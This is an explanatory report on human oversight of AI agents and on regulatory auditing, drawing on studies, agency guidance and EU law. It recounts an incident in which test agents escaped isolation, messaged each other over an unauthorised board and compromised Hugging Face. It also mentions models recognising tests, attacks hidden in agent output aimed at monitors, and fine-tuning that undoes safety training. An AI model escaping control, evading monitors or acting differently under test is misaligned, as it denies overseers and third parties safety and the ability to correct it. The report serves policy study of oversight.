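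Many therefore used shortcuts. They assumed that an agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and thinking the code "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, but the shortcuts can fail together. If an agent misunderstands a requirement, that mistake can carry into the plan, the code, the tests and the summary, and a developer who checks all four against each other will find that they agree. One developer wanted people to take full responsibility for the tests and then ignore the code. This would give the agent's work an independent standard to meet, but it would protect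 users only from problems that someone had thought to test for.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the tasks were small. The study relied on developers' own accounts of what they did, and it did not count the errors they caught. Since these were experienced users at well-resourced companies, other people probably find overseeing agents harder.

### The Hugging Face incident

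In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access, and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

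OpenAI was relying on isolation, so its staff most needed to watch whether the agents stayed inside their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping. Better monitoring can help people notice such signs, but it doesn't help if they fail to act on them.

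The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they were already invalid. Hugging Face had responded to the intrusion before OpenAI knew that it was the source.

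OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited this investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. The outside investigators therefore did not examine most of the period in which staff missed the warnings, and the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of it.

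At ten seconds each, a person would have needed more than 190 hours to read all those messages and files. But the existence of the message board was enough to show that something was wrong.

OpenAI's report lists tighter network limits, more confined test environments, regular automated security tests, better monitoring and alerts, and a centralised process for responding to incidents. OpenAI also plans to monitor the agents' written reasoning more. It claims that safeguards it already used in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the company had the technology to detect the incident but had not applied it to its own research. Testers may have good reason to remove safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous tasks, since they want to learn what it can do, but removing them is a reason to monitor the model more closely.

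### What three US agencies recommend

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies were the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the standards institute NIST, through its AI testing centre CAISSI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the practices call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term.

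According to the National Law Review, the agencies define a *control incident* as one in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The Hugging Face breach appears to meet this definition, but an incident in which an agent followed an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page would not. A *near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

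Distinguishing an agent that exceeds its task from one that an attacker has hijacked helps investigators, because the two problems need different remedies. The distinction matters much less to the people whose systems the agent damages.

The agencies advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. Operators should give agents only the access they need, put monitoring systems out of their reach, and plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. They should also test the monitors, since an agent's output might contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. After an incident, they should stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. People should verify the key facts and cross-check them using AI models from a different family, which are less likely to share the original model's blind spots.

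Operators should start or resume training, testing or deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA. This makes identifiable people answerable for the decision and prevents a junior engineer from restarting agents just because a deadline is close. But leaders may also be under pressure to restart, because idle agents lose the company time and money, so technical checks are at least as important. Operators should confirm that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work, and show that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did.

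In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticises the practices. He counts about 30 reports of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and says about half of the incidents reached someone outside. The practices are written for AI companies and offer much less guidance to organisations that an escaped agent might attack. They advise companies to notify victims and share evidence with them, but this is voluntary unless a law requires it.

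### Can oversight keep up?

Sceptics argue that human oversight cannot scale, because agents are multiplying and working faster while people still read at the same speed. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The sceptics' argument is convincing as a case against having people approve every action. Anthropic concludes that laws should not require such approval and should focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since approvals slow down its product, but the behaviour of its testers and users supports the conclusion.

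People can oversee agents' permissions, limits and samples of their work instead of each action. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, this moves much of the job from real-time to systemic oversight. The amount of work then depends much less on how many actions the agents take. A reviewer who reads 300 records at random has a 95% chance of encountering at least one case of a problem that affects 1% of all records, whether there are ten thousand records or ten million.

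About 700 of 1,200 agents at OpenAI joined the attack, so a random sample of five agents would have had a 99% chance of including at least one that took part. Someone would still have had to read the records in time, understand them and stop the agents.

Sampling is very unlikely to catch rare disasters. If one record in 100,000 contains a catastrophic action, a reviewer who reads 300 has only a 0.3% chance of seeing it, and by then it may be too late to prevent the harm. Organisations have to prevent these cases by limiting what agents can reach, and at OpenAI the limits failed. The reply is persuasive for common problems, but for rare and irreversible ones it depends on whether organisations can build limits that increasingly capable agents can't get around.

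An experiment could settle much of this. Independent researchers could randomly assign the same long tasks, with some dangerous actions planted in them, to teams using different oversight arrangements. They would count the harmful actions that got through, the safe ones that were blocked, and the hours people spent, then repeat the test with ten times as many agents. If harm per task stayed low and human hours rose much more slowly than the number of agents, oversight would be scaling. Some of the agents should try to evade their monitors, and some of the people should be supervising their own real projects.

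Records of real incidents would also help, especially if they showed how long each incident went unnoticed and who noticed it first. The TechRadar article reports that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The sceptics will have a weaker case if these delays shrink while companies run many more agents, but it will be hard to argue that companies are overseeing their agents effectively if outsiders keep discovering the incidents first.

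## How can a regulator check an AI system and the people overseeing it?

A regulator can check an AI system by testing it, reading the company's records and examining the model itself. It can check the people overseeing the system by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Both kinds of check require access that companies usually control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent assessment of leading AI companies, notes that outsiders can often only send a model questions, and that the developer decides whether they can do even that.

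Outsiders rarely see a model's training data or a company's internal test results. They may not know that a model exists if the company uses it only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were running in one of OpenAI's tests.

Reviewers' working conditions are just as hard to see. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that a policy promising "human review" does not specify who the reviewer is, what they see, how long they have or whether they can reject an output without penalty. The commentary borrows a distinction from auditing between a stated control, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it worked. An employer that sends a regulator its oversight policy has supplied only the stated control.

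### Questions, documents and internals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With *black-box access*, an examiner can only give the system inputs and read its outputs. *Grey-box access* gives the examiner limited further information, such as the probability that a language model gave to each word. *White-box access* lets the examiner inspect the model's internals. *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how the company built and uses the system.

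| Access | What the examiner gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the examiner's own questions | That a particular failure occurs | What causes it, and whether there are others |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Where a fault may have come from, and what the company knew | Whether the documents are complete and match the model's behaviour |
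| White-box | Parameters and internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune the model | Failures and suppressed abilities that ordinary questions miss | Whether there are faults that current methods cannot detect |

A black-box test, done without seeing inside the system, can prove that a fault exists by producing it, as when a hiring system ranks the same CV lower under a foreign name. But no limited set of questions can prove that a system has no faults. The examiner also cannot tell which part of a product caused a response. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a poison because of its training or because a separate filter blocked the answer, and if it was the filter, anyone who removes it may get the answer. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

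A company's documents help an examiner decide what to test. If the company trained its model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, the examiner can test the model for the biases that group is likely to have. The company's test results show which risks it has examined and which it has neglected. Documents can also show how managers responded to a bad result, which no test of the model can reveal. However, the company wrote these documents, so the examiner needs access to the model to check their claims.

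An examiner with access to a system's internals, called white-box access, can attack it much more efficiently. The mathematics used to adjust the system's parameters in training can instead be used to adjust its input, such as the pixels of an image, until the system misclassifies it. This is harder with text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, but researchers have found ways to approximate it. Some attacks they developed on openly available models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so an examiner without white-box access to a system can sometimes test it with attacks developed on other models.

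An examiner who can fine-tune a model can also look for abilities that training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This check matters most if customers can fine-tune the model or if someone might steal it.

A model's internals can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A black-box test might compare its answers to conservatives and liberals and find no difference, but the chatbot could still pander on a subject that nobody tested. With white-box access, the examiner can try to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If this fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This evidence is stronger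 than the black-box result but not conclusive, because the prediction method may have missed the information.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any type of model and provide evidence about the system itself. The paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that overloaded providers sometimes switch evaluators to a weaker model without telling them.

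The two positions are compatible, since a minimum level of access may not be enough. How much access an examiner needs depends on the claim being checked. Submitting thousands of paired CVs can show whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently. To check a claim that a frontier model cannot help anyone build a weapon, an examiner needs to fine-tune the model, see internal test results and probably have white-box access.

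### Time and secrets

An evaluator with excellent access to a model can still run out of time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate part of access. According to the paper, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies may also limit how many questions an evaluator can send. If the limit were 1,000 a day, an evaluator could run 5,000 tests in five days. Even if the model passed every test, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,700 cases.

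The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of general-purpose AI models to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It describes this as "best practice", the "state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but does not specify what any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each term. They equate "best practice" with black-box access and minimal information, which they think might be suitable for a minor update. "State of the art" means partial access to internals and substantial information, and "more innovative" means full access. Under this proposal, a company that advertises "best practice" may be giving evaluators the lowest of the three levels of access.

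Companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and one who works for several companies could carry one company's secrets to another. But companies can reduce these risks without refusing access. Evaluators can run their tests on the company's servers without being able to copy the parameters, or develop the tests on a mock version of the model. They can also work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

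### Planting errors to test the overseers

An examiner who has access to the model learns little from it about the people who oversee it. Their employer may offer as evidence how often they override the system, but staff may rarely override a system because it works well or because they approve its mistakes without checking.

Two offices can have the same override rate but very different numbers of errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions a month in each office, and staff override 20 of them, or 2%. In the first office, the AI makes 25 errors. Staff correct 18 and wrongly reverse two correct decisions, which leaves nine errors. In the second office, the AI makes 150 errors and staff choose which decisions to override more or less at random. About three overrides correct an error and 17 create one, which leaves about 164 errors.

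A regulator can plant cases with known errors to test whether the people overseeing an AI system catch them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

Suppose the examiner slips 40 wrong recommendations into an employer's ordinary workload, and reviewers catch 28. Their catch rate is 28/40 = 70%, but with so few cases, luck could have made the result better or worse than their usual performance. A true catch rate *p* is reasonably consistent with the result if

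|0.70 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40).

The square root is the standard deviation of the measured rate due to chance, and about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate. Solving for *p* gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. If a regulator required reviewers to catch at least 60% of errors, this test could not establish whether the employer complied. An interval of plus or minus five percentage points would require about 320 planted errors.

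Even that wide interval assumes that each planted error is an independent test. If ten reviewers saw four errors each, seven might have caught all four while the other three caught none. The total would still be 28, but the examiner would in effect have tested only ten people, and the interval for the share who are competent would run from about 40% to 89%. An examiner should therefore check which reviewers missed which errors. An employer can retrain three people who approve everything, but if everyone misses the same type of error, the problem is more likely to be the interface or the instructions.

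The examiner also has to include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 40 errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, reviewers who catch 70% of its errors reduce the total number of errors only if they override fewer than about 3.7% of its correct outputs. To be 95% confident that the reviewers stay below that limit, the examiner would need to test them on about 80 correct outputs and find no overrides.

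### How planted errors can mislead

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. An examiner might change a qualified applicant's recommendation to "reject", which a careful reviewer should notice. But if the system's real fault is that it slightly undervalues foreign degrees, reviewers could catch every planted error and still miss that fault. The best test cases therefore come from the system's own past mistakes, although an employer that has never looked for mistakes will know of few.

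If the examiner plants 40 errors among 200 cases, reviewers will soon realise that something is wrong and start to check more carefully. Spreading the same 40 errors over 8,000 cases is more realistic but takes longer. The test should be unannounced, because reviewers who expect it will be more careful than usual.

Staff may resent secret tests, and an employer that punishes every missed error will encourage reviewers to override the AI system too often. The examiner must also prevent planted errors from affecting real people, either by using invented applicants or by stopping the decision before it takes effect.

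A sensible audit would plant errors in the outputs that reviewers check, to see whether they notice particular kinds. It would also take a random sample of real outputs that reviewers accepted and have independent experts judge those cases again without seeing the AI's answer, to show how often errors get through.

### When is a log good evidence?

A log can show what happened in a particular case, but only if it contains the right information. A court or regulator might ask a yes-or-no question about an AI agent, such as whether a person was able to intervene. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that they can answer such a question from a log only if the log labels events by the relevant legal category and records the relationship between events that the answer depends on.

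A log might show that an agent requested a payment at 14:02:10 and made it at 14:02:11, with an employee listed as the responsible person. But it might not show whether the employee had permission to stop the payment, whether a warning reached their screen, or whether one second was long enough to act. An investigator could then suspect that oversight was impossible but could not prove it. Making the log tamper-proof would not help, because those facts were never recorded.

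In another of Janssen's examples, one agent reads confidential documents about a company takeover and a second agent sends messages to a trading desk. Each action is permitted. The legal question is whether information from the documents reached the traders, which a list of permitted actions cannot show. The log would have to record where the contents of each message came from.

Janssen's criterion is close to a truism, since no record can prove a fact that depends on information it doesn't contain. It is useful as a checklist for companies that assume that storing more data will satisfy an investigator. He calls the two features necessary but not sufficient, because a log can have both and still be false or incomplete. He has also designed an experiment in which three groups of experts would try to answer the same questions using different kinds of log, but his report contains no results.

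The criterion does not cover fairness or other properties of many decisions taken together, so logs and planted errors are useful for different purposes. A good log can show that a particular reviewer had four minutes, the relevant documents and the authority to refuse, but measuring how often reviewers in that position catch a mistake requires a test with planted errors.

### 488 questions about a hiring tool

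Regulators can also ask companies to explain their arrangements, and researchers have written detailed questions for hiring systems. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the AI Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The list is for providers that build hiring systems on another company's language model.

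Several of the questions would help an inspector: what information the overseer receives in each case, when it would be appropriate to override the system, how the system records overrides, and what happens when two reviewers disagree. A provider that had never considered these questions would struggle to answer them.

The questions on human oversight don't cover what share of the system's errors overseers catch. A provider could describe its training, its warnings about automation bias and its stop button in great detail without having tested whether they work. If the questions also covered the results of a planted-error test, including the number of cases and the rate of wrongful overrides, a regulator would learn more from that answer than from the answers to many of the existing questions.

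The hiring company and its software supplier may also be unable to answer some questions about the underlying model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the model's developer must give fairly general documentation to companies that build on it, while more detailed technical documentation is reserved for the authorities. An inspector who wants to know why a hiring system misreads certain CVs may therefore have to ask the model's developer.

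### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its AI Office to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how the office can evaluate a model, and allows much more access than evaluators have usually received. The Commission can demand a model's parameters, its source code and access to the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also set a deadline and minimum technical standards, such as how quickly the model must respond.

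The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging of what the examiners do. This addresses one of the weaknesses that Casper and colleagues identified, because it keeps the developer from seeing the examiners' questions and adjusting its model to pass them.

The Commission chooses the examiners, who can be its own staff or independent experts, including members of a 60-person scientific panel that advises it. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert's appointment but can't veto it. The regulation's rules on evaluations don't specify who pays the experts and don't require the Commission to publish the results. Since the Commission must also protect business secrets, the public may learn that it examined a model without learning much about what it found.

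In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. It can also fine developers up to the same maximum that applies to breaches of the human oversight duties.

So far, the European Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data received questions about the missing summaries and about copyright. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for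 information* that the document was titled "Simple request for information", but companies that ignore such a request or give misleading answers risk a fine.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which agents had escaped from tests, including how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she added that the Commission lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and thought that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Even an honest company cannot report incidents it does not know about, which limits any system of self-reporting.

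In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

Any case may depend on whether the law covers what happens inside a laboratory. The AI Act contains exemptions for research, and Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemptions apply, the Commission might be able to examine every detail of a released model but have much less power over a more capable one that the company is still testing.

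The AI Office also needs enough people to use its powers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

None of this yet helps a regulator test the people who oversee a hiring or credit system. National authorities will enforce most of the rules for these systems, and the AI Act's oversight duties for them apply only from December 2027. Until then, an EU employer that tests its reviewers with planted errors will mostly do so voluntarily, or to defend itself in a data protection case.

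### Audits and promises in the United States

American states have looked more to private auditors. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. Another bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors, through which people could report an auditor's misconduct.

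A register would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not remove their main temptation to overlook problems. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the next contract. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by having a public body assign auditors and pay them from a fee charged to all developers. They could also require auditors to publish what access they had and how long they spent, so that readers can tell a thorough examination from a week of black-box testing.

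In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This could be faster than any of these laws. Embedded evaluators could examine models the public has never seen and might notice warning signs like those OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face.

But a voluntary promise leaves the company free to decide whom to admit, what to show them and when to end the arrangement. When OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack, it limited their investigation to the events of one week. Embedded evaluators will be a much stronger check if they can choose what to investigate and publish their findings without the company's approval.

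## Why should AI researchers and policymakers work together, and what could go wrong?

A regulator can test human oversight only if someone has turned the legal duty into something measurable, such as a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. Legislators write the duty, but researchers usually know more about how to measure it. The argument that the two groups should work closely together rests on four claims:

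1. Rules about AI need terms that someone can measure.
2. Most of the knowledge needed to measure them belongs to researchers, many of whom work for AI companies.
3. The technology changes faster than legislatures can change the law.
4. Researchers know less than policymakers about law, public institutions and the competing interests that a rule affects.

If these four claims are true, neither researchers nor policymakers can write good rules alone. The claims are broadly right, but they support some kinds of collaboration much better than others.

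### How well does the argument hold up?

Measurable terms matter most in rules meant to prevent harm. Legislatures often manage without them. Courts have long applied "reasonable care", which nobody can measure, by looking closely at particular cases, much as the Amsterdam judges did with Uber's reviews of its drivers. But courts rule after the harm, on a few cases, with witnesses. An authority that checks thousands of hiring decisions, or a system that nobody has used yet, needs a measure and a pass mark.

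The claim about knowledge is also mostly right. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) says that most policymakers lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a new AI technology is safe and have to depend on experts. The paper doesn't measure this, but there are examples that support it. The US Department of Transportation needed NASA's help to investigate drivers' reports that their Toyotas were accelerating unintentionally (Brundage and Bryson, 2016, *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*). Companies employ many of the experts. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

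However, human oversight also depends on knowledge that AI companies have no special access to. Psychologists know how attention fades during a long shift, and staff in a Polish job centre could have told the ministry that they had no time to question a profile. The researchers involved should include psychologists, and ministries should also consult the staff who use the systems.

Legislation moves more slowly than the technology. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, and its oversight duties for hiring systems will apply from December 2027. By then, employers may be using agents that search for candidates and write to them. DeFranco and Biersmith conclude that science has to come before policy. They recall that some people feared the speed of early trains would cause mental unrest, and that regulators considered requiring six-foot walls beside the tracks.

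Brundage and Bryson argued that policy includes paying for research and setting standards as well as regulation, and that it can matter most while a technology is young. They were replying to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who in 2015 called it "much too early to think about regulation". Their view is better, because a government that waits for the science may find that nobody has done the research it needs.

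Research findings go out of date. Many of the experiments on how people check AI outputs used models from 2023 or earlier. A legislature can deal with this by putting the duty of oversight in the law and the numerical requirements in a technical standard, which is easier to revise. But whoever writes the standard then has a lot of power.

Researchers can lack the legal expertise to spot problems with a system. A statistician could have made the debt calculations in Australia's Robodebt scheme more accurate without noticing that the government had no legal authority to use averages in this way, a problem that lawyers advising officials noticed in 2014.

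Together, the four claims show that researchers and policymakers should exchange knowledge, but not that AI companies should help decide how strict a rule is.

### What technical work can do for policy

*Technical AI governance* means technical analysis and tools that help to choose, carry out or enforce AI policy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes three ways it can help. It can *identify* problems that need a response, *inform* the choice between responses, and *enhance* the options by making a rule enforceable.

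Researchers can help policymakers identify problems with oversight, compare safeguards, and enforce standards. Anthropic found that most of its testers approved dangerous commands, which revealed a problem with asking people to approve each action. It also gave the same commands to an AI reviewer, which helped others compare the two safeguards. A tool that planted realistic errors in any employer's hiring software would let an authority enforce a minimum rate for catching them.

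Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems by task, such as assessing a system, getting access to it or verifying a claim about it, and by target, such as data, computing hardware or models. One of their examples is *watermarking*, which adds a hidden signal to AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Policymakers in several countries had embraced the idea, although nobody knew whether existing methods would meet their goals or keep working as AI improved.

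Some of these problems have changed since then. Outside examiners used to depend on companies' goodwill for access to a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand a general-purpose model's parameters. Reliable evaluation has become harder in one respect, because some models now recognise when they are being tested. Evaluating groups of agents, another problem on the list, became urgent when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together.

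Reuel and colleagues warn against relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values. Their own tools could also do harm. For example, hardware that reveals when a company is secretly training a huge model could let a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work.

### Different definitions of AI

A law on AI has to define AI, but researchers and policymakers have tended to define it differently. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) surveyed researchers and analysed 40 policy documents by governments, companies and other organisations. It distinguished definitions that compare a system with human thought or behaviour from definitions based on how well the system reasons or achieves a goal.

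In a survey of 86 researchers, 65% preferred a definition of AI based on reasoning or goals. In a set of 40 policy documents, 57% of the definitions emphasised a comparison with people. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

How people define AI affects which systems a law covers. A definition about imitating the human mind draws attention to machines that do not exist yet. When Krafft and colleagues asked another 98 researchers about particular technologies, 80% agreed that automatic number plate readers are based on AI, and 74% agreed that software that compares police booking photographs is. Earlier research had found that city employees did not regard either as AI. Officials applying a city AI law might therefore leave out both tools, although the police already use them.

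The gap between the two groups is less clear than these figures suggest. Some of the policy documents came from companies such as Microsoft, so researchers may have helped write them. Krafft and colleagues also checked their result by searching for the word "human", which appeared in 28% of the researchers' own definitions and 62% of those in the documents. They recommend a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". But their search would have put this definition in the wrong group because it contains the word "human".

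The OECD's definition of AI covers number plate readers without mentioning minds. It may be broad enough to cover Robodebt, which relied on simple arithmetic. Many researchers would object to calling Robodebt AI, but a legislator who wanted to protect benefit claimants might reasonably include it.

### Limits based on computing power

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

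training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × pieces of text.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion pieces of text would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 60% of the threshold.

When the EU negotiated the Act, developers made models more capable mainly by training larger ones on more text, so training computation was a reasonable guide to ability. Newer methods weaken that connection. Developers can have a model write out long reasoning before it answers. Writing 50 times as much text per question takes roughly 50 times as much computation, but none of that counts as training. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability with much less computation. The small model may stay below the threshold unless the rule counts the computation that produced those answers.

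Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that computing power can be a poor guide to risk, but argue that it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well themselves. They also argue that a badly placed computing-power threshold causes only some unnecessary paperwork if crossing it means registering a model with the government, but is a much more serious mistake if crossing it means a ban.

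Researchers working alone might reject the AI Act's threshold as crude and offer nothing that an authority could apply on the day a company releases a model. Without researchers' advice, legislators might keep the threshold after it stops identifying the most capable models. The Act allows the Commission to revise the threshold and to designate models below it, but only people who follow the research will know when to do so.

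### Fairness measures and discrimination law

Engineers often test a system for discrimination by comparing numbers between groups, but those numbers do not establish whether the system discriminates unlawfully, which is what a court has to decide. For example, a lender might receive applications from 100 men and 100 women, of whom 60 men and 40 women would repay a loan. A perfect model would approve exactly those 100 people, so it would make no errors for either group and would pass a test that requires equal error rates. But it would approve 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The women's approval rate would be 67% of the men's, which fails the 80% threshold that some providers use.

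The lender could pass both tests by deliberately making bad loans. Suppose it approves everyone who would repay, plus a share *f* of the people in each group who would not. It would approve 60 + 40*f* men and 40 + 60*f* women, and would pass the 80% test only if

40 + 60*f* ≥ 0.8 × (60 + 40*f*).

This requires *f* to be at least 8/28, so the lender would have to approve about 29% of the people who would not repay.

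Under EU law, by contrast, a rule that looks neutral but puts women at a particular disadvantage can still be lawful if the lender has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Engineers who improved the ratio by giving women a lower cut-off score could break the law by treating applicants differently because of their sex. Such treatment can be unlawful even when accurate statistics support it. In 2011, the EU Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on that basis.

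If engineers and lawyers work separately, a provider may spend a lot of money on passing a test that no court applies. By working with lawyers, engineers can produce evidence that a court needs. For example, they might show that removing one variable from a lender's model would halve the gap between men and women and barely affect accuracy, which would make it hard for the lender to argue that using the variable was necessary.

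### Should regulation wait for evidence?

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should hold evidence of a risk to a high standard before adopting "highly committal" policies. Newsom's office then worked with a group of academics, who set out their advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

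Rules made without evidence can be expensive and fail to reduce the risks they are meant to address. Supporters of evidence-based policy therefore want governments to consider *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as a search engine. If AI adds little to the danger of biological weapons, a government might achieve more by controlling the sale of materials needed to make them than by regulating AI.

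They also want policy to produce evidence. Their proposals include encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring companies to publish more about their safety practices, and monitoring harm after release. They also propose legal protection for outside researchers, who may have to get around a model's safeguards to study misuse and can lose their accounts or face legal action for it.

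Casper and colleagues object to making action wait for evidence, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and a clean record can hide a serious danger. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are enough to rule out a failure rate above about 28% with 95% confidence, but not a lower one.

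Industries have also used uncertainty to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues print three quotations without names, from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a scientist arguing against climate action in 1990, and members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and they are hard to tell apart. The comparison is a good warning but a weak argument, since people who sincerely want more evidence would use much the same words.

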